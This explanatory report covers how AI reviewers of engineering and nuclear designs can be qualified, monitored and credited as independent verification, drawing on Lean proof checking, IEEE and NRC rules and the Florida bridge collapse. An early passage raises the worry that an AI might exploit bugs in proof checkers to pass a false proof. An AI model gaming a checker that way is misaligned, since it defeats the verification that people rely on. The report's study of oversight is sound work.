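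Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author could otherwise add the desired conclusion as an assumption. He used Claude Code to run his checks, but anyone can repeat them without an AI.

According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), nobody yet understood the proof when the community certified it. The certainty comes from the checkers, so they need scrutiny too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass a false proof, though Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. One remedy was to add more checkers, since a bug in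 one is unlikely to be in all the others, and there are now 36. Another was con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

### A structural design system with an outside check

Engineering calculations rarely have proofs, but a program can often check them. In Luo and colleagues' system for structural design under Chinese design codes, a language model proposes the dimensions of beams, trusses and frames. A finite-element solver then calculates how the structure would bend under load, and another program checks the proposal against the codes. If the deflection is, for example, 21 percent over the limit, the model receives that figure and tries again, up to ten times.

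Without this feedback, 56.8 percent of designs for 44 test structures complied with the code, whether the system used a single prompt, one agent with tools, or a team of five agents. With the feedback, 98.6 percent complied. About six of 440 runs ended with a design that still failed, and all of these designs were frames with an unsuitable basic layout. The system marked them as failed and left them to the engineer.

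The solver has its own tests, ten standard structures with known answers, which a company could use as part of its qualification. Results for simple beams must be within 1 percent of the textbook solution. Results for the other structures must be within 2 to 3 percent of a reference value, which mostly comes from separate commercial software. Any change to the solver has to pass all ten tests. The standards were written for small programs with fixed behaviour, such as this solver.

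Replacing the language model with one from another company made no detectable difference to compliance, though the comparison covered only five structures. The result makes sense because a worse model would mostly need more attempts. An organisation that relies on the outside check therefore has less to requalify when its model changes.

A company could turn this into a reviewer by having the AI read a submitted drawing, extract the spans, loads and dimensions, and pass them to the solver. The AI might misread a dimension. The design system guards against this by showing the user a sketch of the structure with its supports and loads before calculating. The method also covers only what the program calculates, here simple two-dimensional structures and a limited set of code rules.

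### Whether the formal rule means what the code means

A checker can confirm that a design satisfies a rule, but not that the rule faithfully represents the engineering code. For example, the plant's leakage limit is 0.1 percent per day for the first reading and 0.075 percent before restart. If an AI translates only the first limit, the checker will run correctly but pass a reading of 0.08 percent before restart, which breaches the plant's rules.

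The structural design system has the same weakness. Its code checker allows a simply supported beam to sag by 1/250 of its span, or 40 millimetres over 10 metres. If someone had typed 1/200 by mistake, the limit would be 50 millimetres and a beam that sags 45 millimetres would pass. The reported compliance rate would probably rise, because the faulty checker also counts which designs comply.

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) finds this problem throughout AI-assisted chip verification, where a tool can accept a property or proof that doesn't capture what the designers intended. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to turn written requirements into formal ones. Some of the formal versions used the program's internal variable names. Engineers who know the program find these easier to read, but a requirement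 written from the program can copy the program's mistakes. Some of the written requirements also could not be expressed in the chosen logic, and some checks went beyond what the requirement asked.

The Riemann proof largely avoided this difficulty. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already written the formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and specialists had vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Alpöge could not adjust the statement to suit his proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.

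Engineering codes have no comparable library, and they contain thousands of rules, many with exceptions and vague words such as "adequate". An organisation can still copy the procedure for its most important rules. An engineer who knows the code should approve each formal rule before anyone applies it to a design. The AI may draft the rules, but designers should not be able to edit the rules used to check their own designs.

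Test cases near the limits help catch mistranslations. For the leakage rule, an engineer would work out from the written text that 0.08 passes as a first reading but fails before restart, and that 0.075 passes before restart. The formal rule must give the same answers. The engineer should write these cases without seeing the AI's version, because otherwise the cases and the formal rule may contain the same misreading. Checking each rule this way takes time, but the organisation can reuse the rule until the code changes. Rules that nobody can state precisely should stay with human reviewers.

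### A model retired in March 2026

Users of an AI reviewer that relies on a language model's judgement need a plan for when the supplier withdraws the model. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to US agencies through a separate government cloud, where it retired the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026. It automatically moved standard customers to GPT-4.1 where a matching service existed. Customers with reserved capacity had to move themselves, and requests to a retired model return an error.

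For a safety reviewer, an error that stops it from working is better than a switch to another model, because someone will notice the error. After a switch, the reviewer keeps producing reports in the same format, but its qualification no longer applies to them.

Microsoft's policy is to notify customers at least 60 days before it retires a model. The replacement is usually available for testing about 90 days before the retirement on the ordinary commercial cloud, but only about 30 days before on the government cloud. For the March retirement, testing could therefore start around the end of December on the commercial cloud and around 1 March on the government cloud, and the notice would be due by 30 January. An agency whose test documents can't leave the government cloud would have about a month to run the acceptance test, examine the unexpected findings and get the result approved. It would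 probably miss the retirement date if it had to write new test cases first.

Microsoft's retirement schedule lists 1 October 2026 for the last version of GPT-4o and 14 October 2027 for GPT-4.1, so an organisation that moved to GPT-4.1 in March 2026 would have about 18 months before it had to change models again. The schedule also lists April 2027 for three of the embedding models that search software relies on, including one that the structural design system uses. An organisation that ran this system on the government cloud would have to convert its whole library with a new embedding model, and the search might then return different clauses even if the language model stayed the same.

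An organisation can avoid being forced to retire a model by running one with downloadable weights on its own computers. The organisation is then responsible for security fixes, and the model will eventually fall behind newer ones.

### Freezing a version and deciding what to retest

Between model retirements, an organisation can usually keep the same version. Microsoft says that a generally available model has fixed weights and that security patches don't affect its output. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* explains that ISO 26262 requires a company to identify the tool, its configuration, its use, the computer environment and the highest ASIL before evaluating the tool. The AI reviewer's acceptance test record already holds most of this information. Each time the software starts, it should compare its current configuration with that record and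 not run if they differ.

Small changes don't all justify a full test, so the organisation should decide in advance what each one triggers.

| Change | What to do before the reviewer goes back into use |
|---|---|
| Security patch that should not affect output | Rerun a small fixed set of documents and look into any difference |
| Amendment to a code in the library | Test questions on the changed clauses |
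| New instructions, search settings or embedding model | Full regression test |
| New model version | Full regression test, then an acceptance test on unused documents |
| New job, or people start reading less | New classification, then an acceptance test for the new use |

A regression test runs the old and new versions of the model on the same documents to see whether anything got worse. The testers should compare the results defect by defect, because two models with the same miss rate can miss different defects. Suppose that, out of 100 defects, the old model finds six that the new one misses, and the new one finds two that the old one misses. A split at least that uneven would occur about 29 percent of the time between equally good models, so the result can't establish whether the new model is worse. An engineer should look at the six new misses, and if any of them could cause serious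 harm, the organisation should not adopt the new model for that kind of check. The comparison requires the old model's full output, so the testers should save it while they can still run that model.

### The log of escaped defects and the decision to withdraw

A log should record every defect found in material the reviewer passed, along with the document, the configuration, the passages the software retrieved, the kind and severity of the defect, and who found it and how. An engineer then works out why the reviewer missed it. If the search didn't return the right clause, other designs that depend on that clause need rechecking. Developers can add the defect to the documents they use to adjust the tool, and a tester should write a similar defect for the hidden acceptance test.

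The organisation can also use the log to check the claim on which it accepted the tool. For example, the reviewer may have found all 60 defects in its acceptance test, which supports a miss rate of at most 4.9 percent. Over the next two years, the organisation learns of 200 defects in the material the tool reviewed, and the log shows it missed 18, or 9 percent. If its true miss rate were 4.9 percent, 18 or more misses would happen only about 1 percent of the time. The real rate is probably higher than 9 percent, because some escaped defects have not been found yet. The organisation should withdraw the reviewer from that job, or at least stop giving it credit for material in which it reports nothing.

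Some events should lead the organisation to suspend the AI reviewer without any calculation. If the reviewer misses a defect that could have caused serious harm, it should be suspended until someone has explained the miss. If the organisation discovers that the model or its settings changed without a test, it should suspend the reviewer and also has to recheck the designs that the reviewer passed after the change. It should also suspend the reviewer if the engineers whose reading justified a TD1 rating have stopped doing that reading, even if the software works as before.

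Suspending an AI reviewer is only practical if people can take over its work. After two years of relying on the tool, a company may have moved its experienced checkers to other jobs, and a manager with a deadline will then find reasons to keep using it despite doubts about its reliability. The qualification file should therefore name the people who would take over the reviews, and they should do some reviews by hand every year.

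## When AI review can count as independent verification

Some projects require an independent party to verify the design, and a company with a qualified AI reviewer may want to submit the AI's report as that verification. If the regulator accepts the report, the company no longer has to find a second engineer, so wrongly accepting it removes a person from the review.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

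The best-known definition of independent verification and validation (IV&V) is in standard 1012 from IEEE, a professional association for engineers. An advisory annex to the 2004 edition divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005). There are newer editions, but NASA uses the same division.

| Form | What it requires | What it protects against | How an AI reviewer can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
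| Technical | People who did not develop the system work out for themselves what the problem is and whether the system solves it | Errors the developers overlook because they are too close to the work | The designers used the same model or reference library |
| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without the developer's approval | Pressure to skip awkward parts or hold back findings | The designers write its instructions or choose its documents |
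| Financial | Someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget | The developer spending the review money on other problems | The project limits its runs or reasoning to save money |

IEEE describes five arrangements with different amounts of independence. In classical IV&V, a separate organisation has all three forms of independence, and regulations generally require this for software whose failure could kill people. In modified IV&V, the main contractor hires the reviewers, who have their own staff and budget but report to a company whose work they are checking. Integrated and embedded reviewers work beside the developers, which gives faster feedback but less independence.

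In internal IV&V, the developer uses its own staff, who know the system well but share the designers' assumptions, managers and budget. An AI reviewer is closest to this arrangement when a reactor developer buys, configures and runs it, even though another company made the model.

IEEE also requires reviewers who share a tool with developers to test it for faults that could hide errors in the product, unless it is an off-the-shelf tool with a long history of use. A supplier might claim this exception for a popular chatbot. The exception makes sense for a compiler, because programmers usually notice when one goes wrong, but people who ask a chatbot to check a design rarely learn what it missed.

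NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) of software for human spaceflight projects, for projects that cost more than $1 billion, and for some smaller projects. NASA's own IV&V centre does the work unless the agency approves another provider. The reviewers can't belong to a company associated with the developer, and there must be no actual or perceived conflict of interest. If one AI company supplied both the developer's drafting tool and the reviewers' model, an outsider could reasonably perceive a conflict, though NASA probably wrote the rule with contractors in mind.

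NASA's experience is also an argument for AI reviewers. Its best engineers worked on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, but NASA still found problems well into the operation of both. The agency credits new tools, methods and people with finding such problems. But the National Academies, in a study of Shuttle software, warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce IV&V just when they should expand it.

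### What the US nuclear rules require

The federal quality assurance rule for nuclear plants, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, is less strict. Under its design control criterion, the NRC requires designs to be checked by "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design". The checkers can be the designer's colleagues, so the rule requires some technical independence but no managerial or financial independence.

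NQA-1, the American nuclear industry's quality assurance standard, is more detailed. According to a comparison of its editions by EFCOG, a group of US energy contractors, the 2017 edition requires a competent verifier and a record of who it was. The designer's supervisor can verify the design only if they did not dictate the design approach, rule out options or set the inputs, or if nobody else in the organisation is competent to verify it. "Cursory supervisory reviews" don't satisfy the standard. If the designers change the design to resolve a finding, someone has to verify the changed design too.

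"Individuals or groups" most naturally means people. But Appendix B also accepts alternate calculations and tests, and engineers already use software for both. An AI could therefore be part of the verification method, with a person as the verifier. Whether that person has verified the design depends on how much they did beyond reading the AI's report.

NQA-1 requires a company using software for design analysis either to accept and control the program before use or to independently verify its results each time. Applied to an AI reviewer, the second option would mean reviewing every unflagged page again, as it would under the aviation rules for tools.

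### The Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018 an unfinished concrete footbridge for Florida International University fell onto a Miami road and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), shows how a review can be nominally independent and still miss a fatal error.

The bridge had an unusual design, so Florida's transport department required a separate firm to verify it with different software and methods from the designer's. The designer, FIGG, had planned to use another of its own offices. After the department objected, FIGG asked for bids from outside firms. Louis Berger offered to do the review for $110,000, and two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. FIGG then set the fee at $61,000 for the same scope, and Louis Berger accepted and also cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

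Louis Berger built its own computer model and analysed the finished bridge as one structure. It did not analyse the stages of construction or the nodes, where the diagonal supports join the rest of the bridge. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested checking the nodes, but that the time and budget for this "was not agreed upon with the designer". The NTSB found no sign that anyone had revised the contract to leave them out.

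FIGG had made calculation errors at a node near the north end, and the node had too little steel to resist the sideways force on it. The bridge failed at that node during construction. The NTSB named FIGG's errors as the probable cause and the inadequate peer review as a contributing factor.

Louis Berger was also unqualified for this kind of review. The transport department had rejected its application in 2013 because its engineers' résumés did not document enough experience with such structures. The department's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger told FIGG that it was qualified. Louis Berger's engineer then signed and sealed letters certifying that an independent review had verified the plans and that the plans met the requirements.

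The reviewing firm used different people and software from the designer, so it had technical independence in the formal sense. But the designer chose the firm and negotiated its fee and schedule, which left it little managerial or financial independence.

An AI reviewer could leave the same gap by modelling only the finished structure, and its report that the bridge "complies with all requirements" would still look complete. The client should ask for a table with a row for each node and a column for each construction stage, with each cell giving the calculated force and the strength available to resist it. Louis Berger's review would have left most of that table empty, and a transport official could have seen this without checking any calculations.

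The last decision before the collapse is a better argument for AI review. Cracks at the node had grown to more than 40 times the width that engineers often accept. FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods in one of the diagonal supports, and the bridge fell while workers were doing this. The NTSB concluded that this was a design change and should have been independently reviewed first. An AI reviewer might have examined the plan within hours, much faster than a human peer review. We don't know whether it would have recognised the danger, but it could at least have pointed out that nobody had reviewed the change.

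### One model as drafter and reviewer

An AI review can count as independent verification only if the AI did not produce the design, its errors differ from the designers', and it is competent for the job. It must also be free from the project's schedule and budget pressures, and someone must be accountable for the result.

Suppose a company uses an AI model to draft a containment test procedure, then uses a new session of the same model to review it. The second session has no memory of writing the draft and no reputation to protect. The company can also point out that NQA-1 lets a designer's colleague verify a design, even if the two have the same training and habits.

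Two sessions of one model have more in common than two colleagues do. Having one session check the other's work is more like an engineer rechecking their own calculation a week later, which is good practice but doesn't meet the rule in Appendix B. Under a sensible reading of that rule, a model that drafted any part of a design counts as one of its designers, and someone or something else has to verify that part.

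A model from a different supplier would satisfy this reading, but the errors may not be much more independent. In Gorbett's experiment, pairs of models from different families jointly accepted only slightly fewer false claims than pairs from the same family.

An AI reviewer can also become a designer during a review. Suppose it reports that a test procedure has the wrong leak limit and proposes a replacement paragraph, which the engineer pastes in. If the AI then approves the new version, it is approving its own text. The software should record which corrections the AI wrote, so that a person can verify them.

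### The same model at the applicant and the regulator

The NRC's chatbot SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model. In January 2026 the agency was also testing ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini for Government for uses such as drafting and summarising (NRC, 2026). Applicants can buy similar products, so the same model may well review an application for both the applicant and the NRC.

The regulator would still have its own staff, budget and legal duties, and it could use different instructions and a different library. It has more managerial and financial independence than any reviewer the applicant could hire. Its weakness is in technical independence, and this gets worse if the applicant can test its design on the AI reviewer before submitting it.

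Suppose a draft contains 100 defects, and the model reliably finds 85 and misses the other 15. The applicant runs the model, fixes the 85 and submits the application. The regulator runs the same model with similar instructions, and it reports no defects. All 15 are still there, because the model can't find them. If the regulator treats its run as an independent second review with a 15 percent miss rate, it will expect only two or three of the 15 to remain.

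The rehearsal made the application safer, so regulators shouldn't forbid it. But they should give their own run of the same model almost no credit. They would learn more from a separate calculation, a check against original test data or a specialist who reads part of the application without any AI findings. Keeping some of the regulator's review questions private would also help, though applicants could object that they have a right to know the criteria they must meet.

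### Competence for the job

Regulators and companies usually judge an engineer's competence from education, experience and references. Few engineers are tested on whether they can find 60 planted defects. An AI reviewer that has passed such a test may therefore have better evidence of competence for the job than the person it would replace.

That evidence supports narrower conclusions, though. An engineer who encounters an unfamiliar type of joint may recognise the problem and ask a specialist, whereas a model may apply a familiar rule and report no defect. Florida's transport department looked for experience with the particular kind of structure, and an organisation should be equally specific when assessing an AI. Success at checking ordinary concrete beams would be little evidence that a model can check the nodes of a concrete truss.

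FIGG relied on Louis Berger's statement and an undated printout from the department's website when it could have asked for the official letter of qualification. A buyer that relies on an AI supplier's benchmark scores makes a similar mistake. It needs its own test results for the version it will use.

Competence also has to stay current. NQA-1 requires companies to re-evaluate people who inspect and test equipment at least every three years, and after a year away from the work. Re-evaluating an AI reviewer at fixed intervals is not enough, because it can change whenever its supplier replaces the model.

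### Who writes the instructions and pays for the runs

IEEE warns that peer pressure can make internal reviewers less aggressive. An AI reviewer has no career, bonus or friendships in the design team to protect, and it won't soften a finding because the chief engineer is annoyed, which is an advantage when a project is late.

However, the people who operate the AI can be under pressure. Suppose the designers instruct it to "treat the pipe-break size in the accident analysis as correct". They may only want to reduce false alarms, but the instruction prevents the AI from questioning an assumption that the whole containment design depends on. An older NRC guide says that verifiers should not have set the design inputs, ruled out design considerations or specified a single approach. Designers who write the reviewer's instructions can do all three through the software.

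Designers can run the reviewer until it approves the design. If it catches a certain defect in 80 percent of runs, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten runs will miss it. The designers could submit that run and delete the others. They might even believe the earlier findings were false alarms.

The budget can also affect the result. In the software experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted many more wrong changes at low reasoning effort. A project manager who chooses the cheaper setting reduces the review much as FIGG did when it cut the fee, and the report may look no different.

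A group outside the project should therefore control the instructions, settings, library and budget. The software should log every run and send the findings to this group and the designers at the same time. IEEE has a similar rule for human reviewers, who report to the developers and the programme's managers simultaneously. The designers can still explain why a finding is wrong, but they shouldn't be able to remove it.

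### What regulators have said

In October 2024 the NRC published a Southwest Research Institute assessment of how well the NRC's rules fit the use of AI. The institute looked at the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. According to the NRC, the existing framework is generally sufficient, though some areas may need clarification.

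The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. One is "implied manual actions", which, according to Nuclear Engineering International, means wording that implies a person will do something an AI might now do. A related category covers radiation safety work, where the guides imply that only certified professionals can do certain tasks. Most of the regulations state what must happen without saying that a human must do it.

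None of the eight categories deals specifically with design verification. The closest is implied manual actions, and Appendix B seems to be an example because it refers to "individuals or groups". A company that used its AI as the verifier would be relying on an interpretation of that phrase that the NRC does not appear to have endorsed.

An NRC working group then considered what guidance to write, and *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes nine options. The group preferred new guidance, which could range from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included new regulations, reliance on existing AI standards and no change. It recommended that each technical area choose the kind of document that suits it, starting with the uses closest to adoption. The group also acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and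 NRC staff both struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

In November 2026 the NRC still described the assessment as a foundation for future work on guidance. Because of an executive order, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) now uses "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", so a search for that guidance on the NRC's website should include those terms too.

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* reports that the principles call for attention to security, data and agreed standards but set out no specific regulatory steps. Dennis, who leads the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work on its AI plan, said at an event that few agreed standards existed and recommended starting from the safety and engineering principles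 that already apply to nuclear plants. The joint principles are too general to settle whether an AI can be a verifier, but Dennis's advice suggests holding it to the same requirements as any other verifier.

The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on a more practical framework for software that reads text. The US part classifies plant event reports and keeps experts involved in the judgements, so it may help more with search and sorting than with design verification.

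Verification by plant owners may become more important. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would change 10 CFR 50.59, which determines when an owner can change a plant without prior NRC approval. According to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, owners could change some analysis methods that now need NRC review if they adopt an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. The owner's verification would then replace the NRC's review, so if an owner gave an AI too much credit, there would be one fewer outside check to catch the mistake.

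### Nuclearn's independent verification agent

Nuclearn, whose software is used at more than 65 reactors, already applies the language of verification to AI. In *Automating 50.59s with AI*, its chief executive, Bradley Fox, lists four checks that people use (self-check, peer check, independent verification and management review) and argues that they work for AI too. He describes how the company divides 50.59 work among several agents. One agent identifies licence requirements, another searches the plant's safety report and a third assesses the technical argument. An "IV Agent" then challenges the analysis, looking for oversights.

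The work has three stages. An applicability determination establishes whether 50.59 covers the change, screening establishes whether the change needs a full evaluation, and the evaluation establishes whether the NRC must approve the change. For each evaluation, there are about ten screenings and a hundred applicability determinations.

Fox reports that when he asked Claude Opus 4.1 for a screening, it produced four questions instead of the two in the industry's guidance. Nuclearn's own system breaks an applicability determination into more than 20 steps and 80 calls to a language model. If each call were right 99 percent of the time and the determination needed all 80 to be right, it would be right only 45 percent of the time. Later checks presumably correct many errors, but Fox gives no miss rate for the system or for the IV Agent.

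Dividing the work this way is sensible, and an agent whose only task is to look for oversights will probably find some. But it is part of the same product as the agents it checks, and it probably uses the same models and document search. It has almost no independence by IEEE's definitions, so "self-check" would be a more accurate name.

Nuclearn could reply that the human process is less independent than it sounds. Fox notes that many people who do this work had similar training, and that the same experienced staff often write the evaluations. Even so, a human verifier can bring knowledge that isn't in the company's documents, and has to sign for the result.

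Fox considers the first two stages ready for use now and says that AI still struggles to match engineers' rigour in full evaluations. The early stages are easier, but a wrong answer there can end the process. If the AI wrongly decides that 50.59 doesn't apply, nobody does the screening or the evaluation. A plant that uses AI for these stages should have an engineer fully review a random sample of the changes the AI excluded.

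### Who signs

A design usually has an engineer in responsible charge, who signs and seals it. Florida defines responsible charge as the degree of control an engineer must keep over engineering decisions made personally or by people they supervise. If a decision could affect public safety, the engineer must consider the alternatives and either make the decision personally or review and approve it before anyone carries it out.

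The definition lets engineers rely on other people's work, so it probably lets them rely on an AI's too. But an engineer who can't explain why the AI passed a connection, or which alternatives it considered, can't easily claim control over the decision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires members to put public safety first, and that duty doesn't transfer to a software supplier. FIGG's contract for the Florida bridge stated that nothing in it relieved the firm of responsibility for errors. AI suppliers are unlikely to accept such a clause for every design their models review.

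The verifier's signature records that someone other than the designer has found the design adequate. NQA-1 requires the record to identify the verifier, and "the AI system" would be a poor entry because nobody can question it later about its reasons, discipline it or revoke its licence. An engineer who signs instead needs to have done a real review. At 20 pages a day, reviewing a 600-page package takes 30 days, so the engineer can't have verified it on the same day as the AI.

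The record should therefore state what the signature covers, for example, "I read sections 3 and 5 in full and settled all 117 AI findings. Nobody read the other sections." Many managers will dislike the last sentence, but it gives the next reviewer accurate information, which the bridge reviewer's certificate did not.

The regulator is responsible for its own decision, but its approval doesn't relieve the applicant of responsibility for the design. An official who signs a safety evaluation needs to understand the reasons for it. Guerra and Khlaaf's objection applies most directly here, since they argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible understand the plant's risks. An AI can help an official understand the reasons sooner, but it can also supply well-written reasons that the official has never tested.

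Nuclear News reports that the Department of Energy's team wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing and hopes its drafting system will eventually produce NQA-1 compliance documents. These might include records of who verified what. An AI can format these records, but the person who did the checking should write the statement of what they checked.

### Four grades of credit

An organisation can decide how much credit each use of AI review deserves without settling whether AI review is "independent" in general. The following scheme, which no regulator has adopted, combines the rules on independence with the evidence an organisation can collect about its own tool.

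| Credit | What the AI's report can do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Help designers improve a draft before the formal review | None, because the human review goes ahead as if the AI did not exist |
| Supporting evidence | Add findings to a full human review; finding nothing counts for nothing | A written job description, a fixed configuration, a log of the documents it opened, and an acceptance test |
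| One of two reviews | Replace one of two separate readings, while a named engineer does the other in full and signs as verifier | All of the above, control by a group outside the project, a separate miss rate for each kind of defect, and a test of the AI and engineer together |
| Sole review | Clear material that nobody else will read | All of the above that apply, a miss rate low enough for the harm a miss could cause, continuing blind re-review of a sample, a named person who accepts responsibility, and the regulator's written agreement |

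An AI review should not count as independent verification if the designers control the reviewer's instructions, or for any part of the design that the reviewer's own model drafted. A good test score doesn't fix either problem. The review also shouldn't count if the reviewer has had no acceptance test, however useful the designers find it.

An AI can count as one of two reviews only if it and the remaining engineer together do at least as well as the original two engineers. Missing fewer defects than one engineer isn't enough. Suppose two engineers each miss 20 percent of defects, and the second misses 40 percent of what the first missed, so together they miss 8 percent. Now suppose an AI that misses 15 percent replaces one of them. In the earlier comparison of working arrangements, such an AI and an engineer would together miss 9 percent if the engineer saw the AI's results before reading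 the design, and 6 percent if the engineer read the design first.

The organisation can test the AI and the engineer as a pair by planting defects in designs. If they both review 36 planted defects and none gets past both of them, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their joint miss rate is just under 8 percent. However, a pair with a true joint miss rate of 6 percent would have only an 11 percent chance of passing. A good pair is more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few joint misses, and the organisation should decide how many to allow before the test starts.

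Sole review requires much stronger evidence. If a missed defect would do enough harm that the miss rate must be below one in a thousand, the AI has to find about 3,000 different defects in a row to show that it meets that limit. No published test of an AI design reviewer comes close to this. For now, sole review makes sense mainly for material where a miss would do little harm, or for material that a qualified program also checks, such as a calculation that uses an approved formula. Even then, US nuclear plants would need the NRC to accept that the arrangement satisfies Appendix B.

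The grade should apply to one kind of defect in one kind of document, so a single package can involve several grades. In a containment test package, an AI might count as one of two reviewers for wrong values, which it finds reliably in tests. It might provide only supporting evidence on missing valves, and get no credit for the pipe-break assumption because it was instructed to accept that figure. The engineer who signs the package then knows to check for missing valves and question the assumption.
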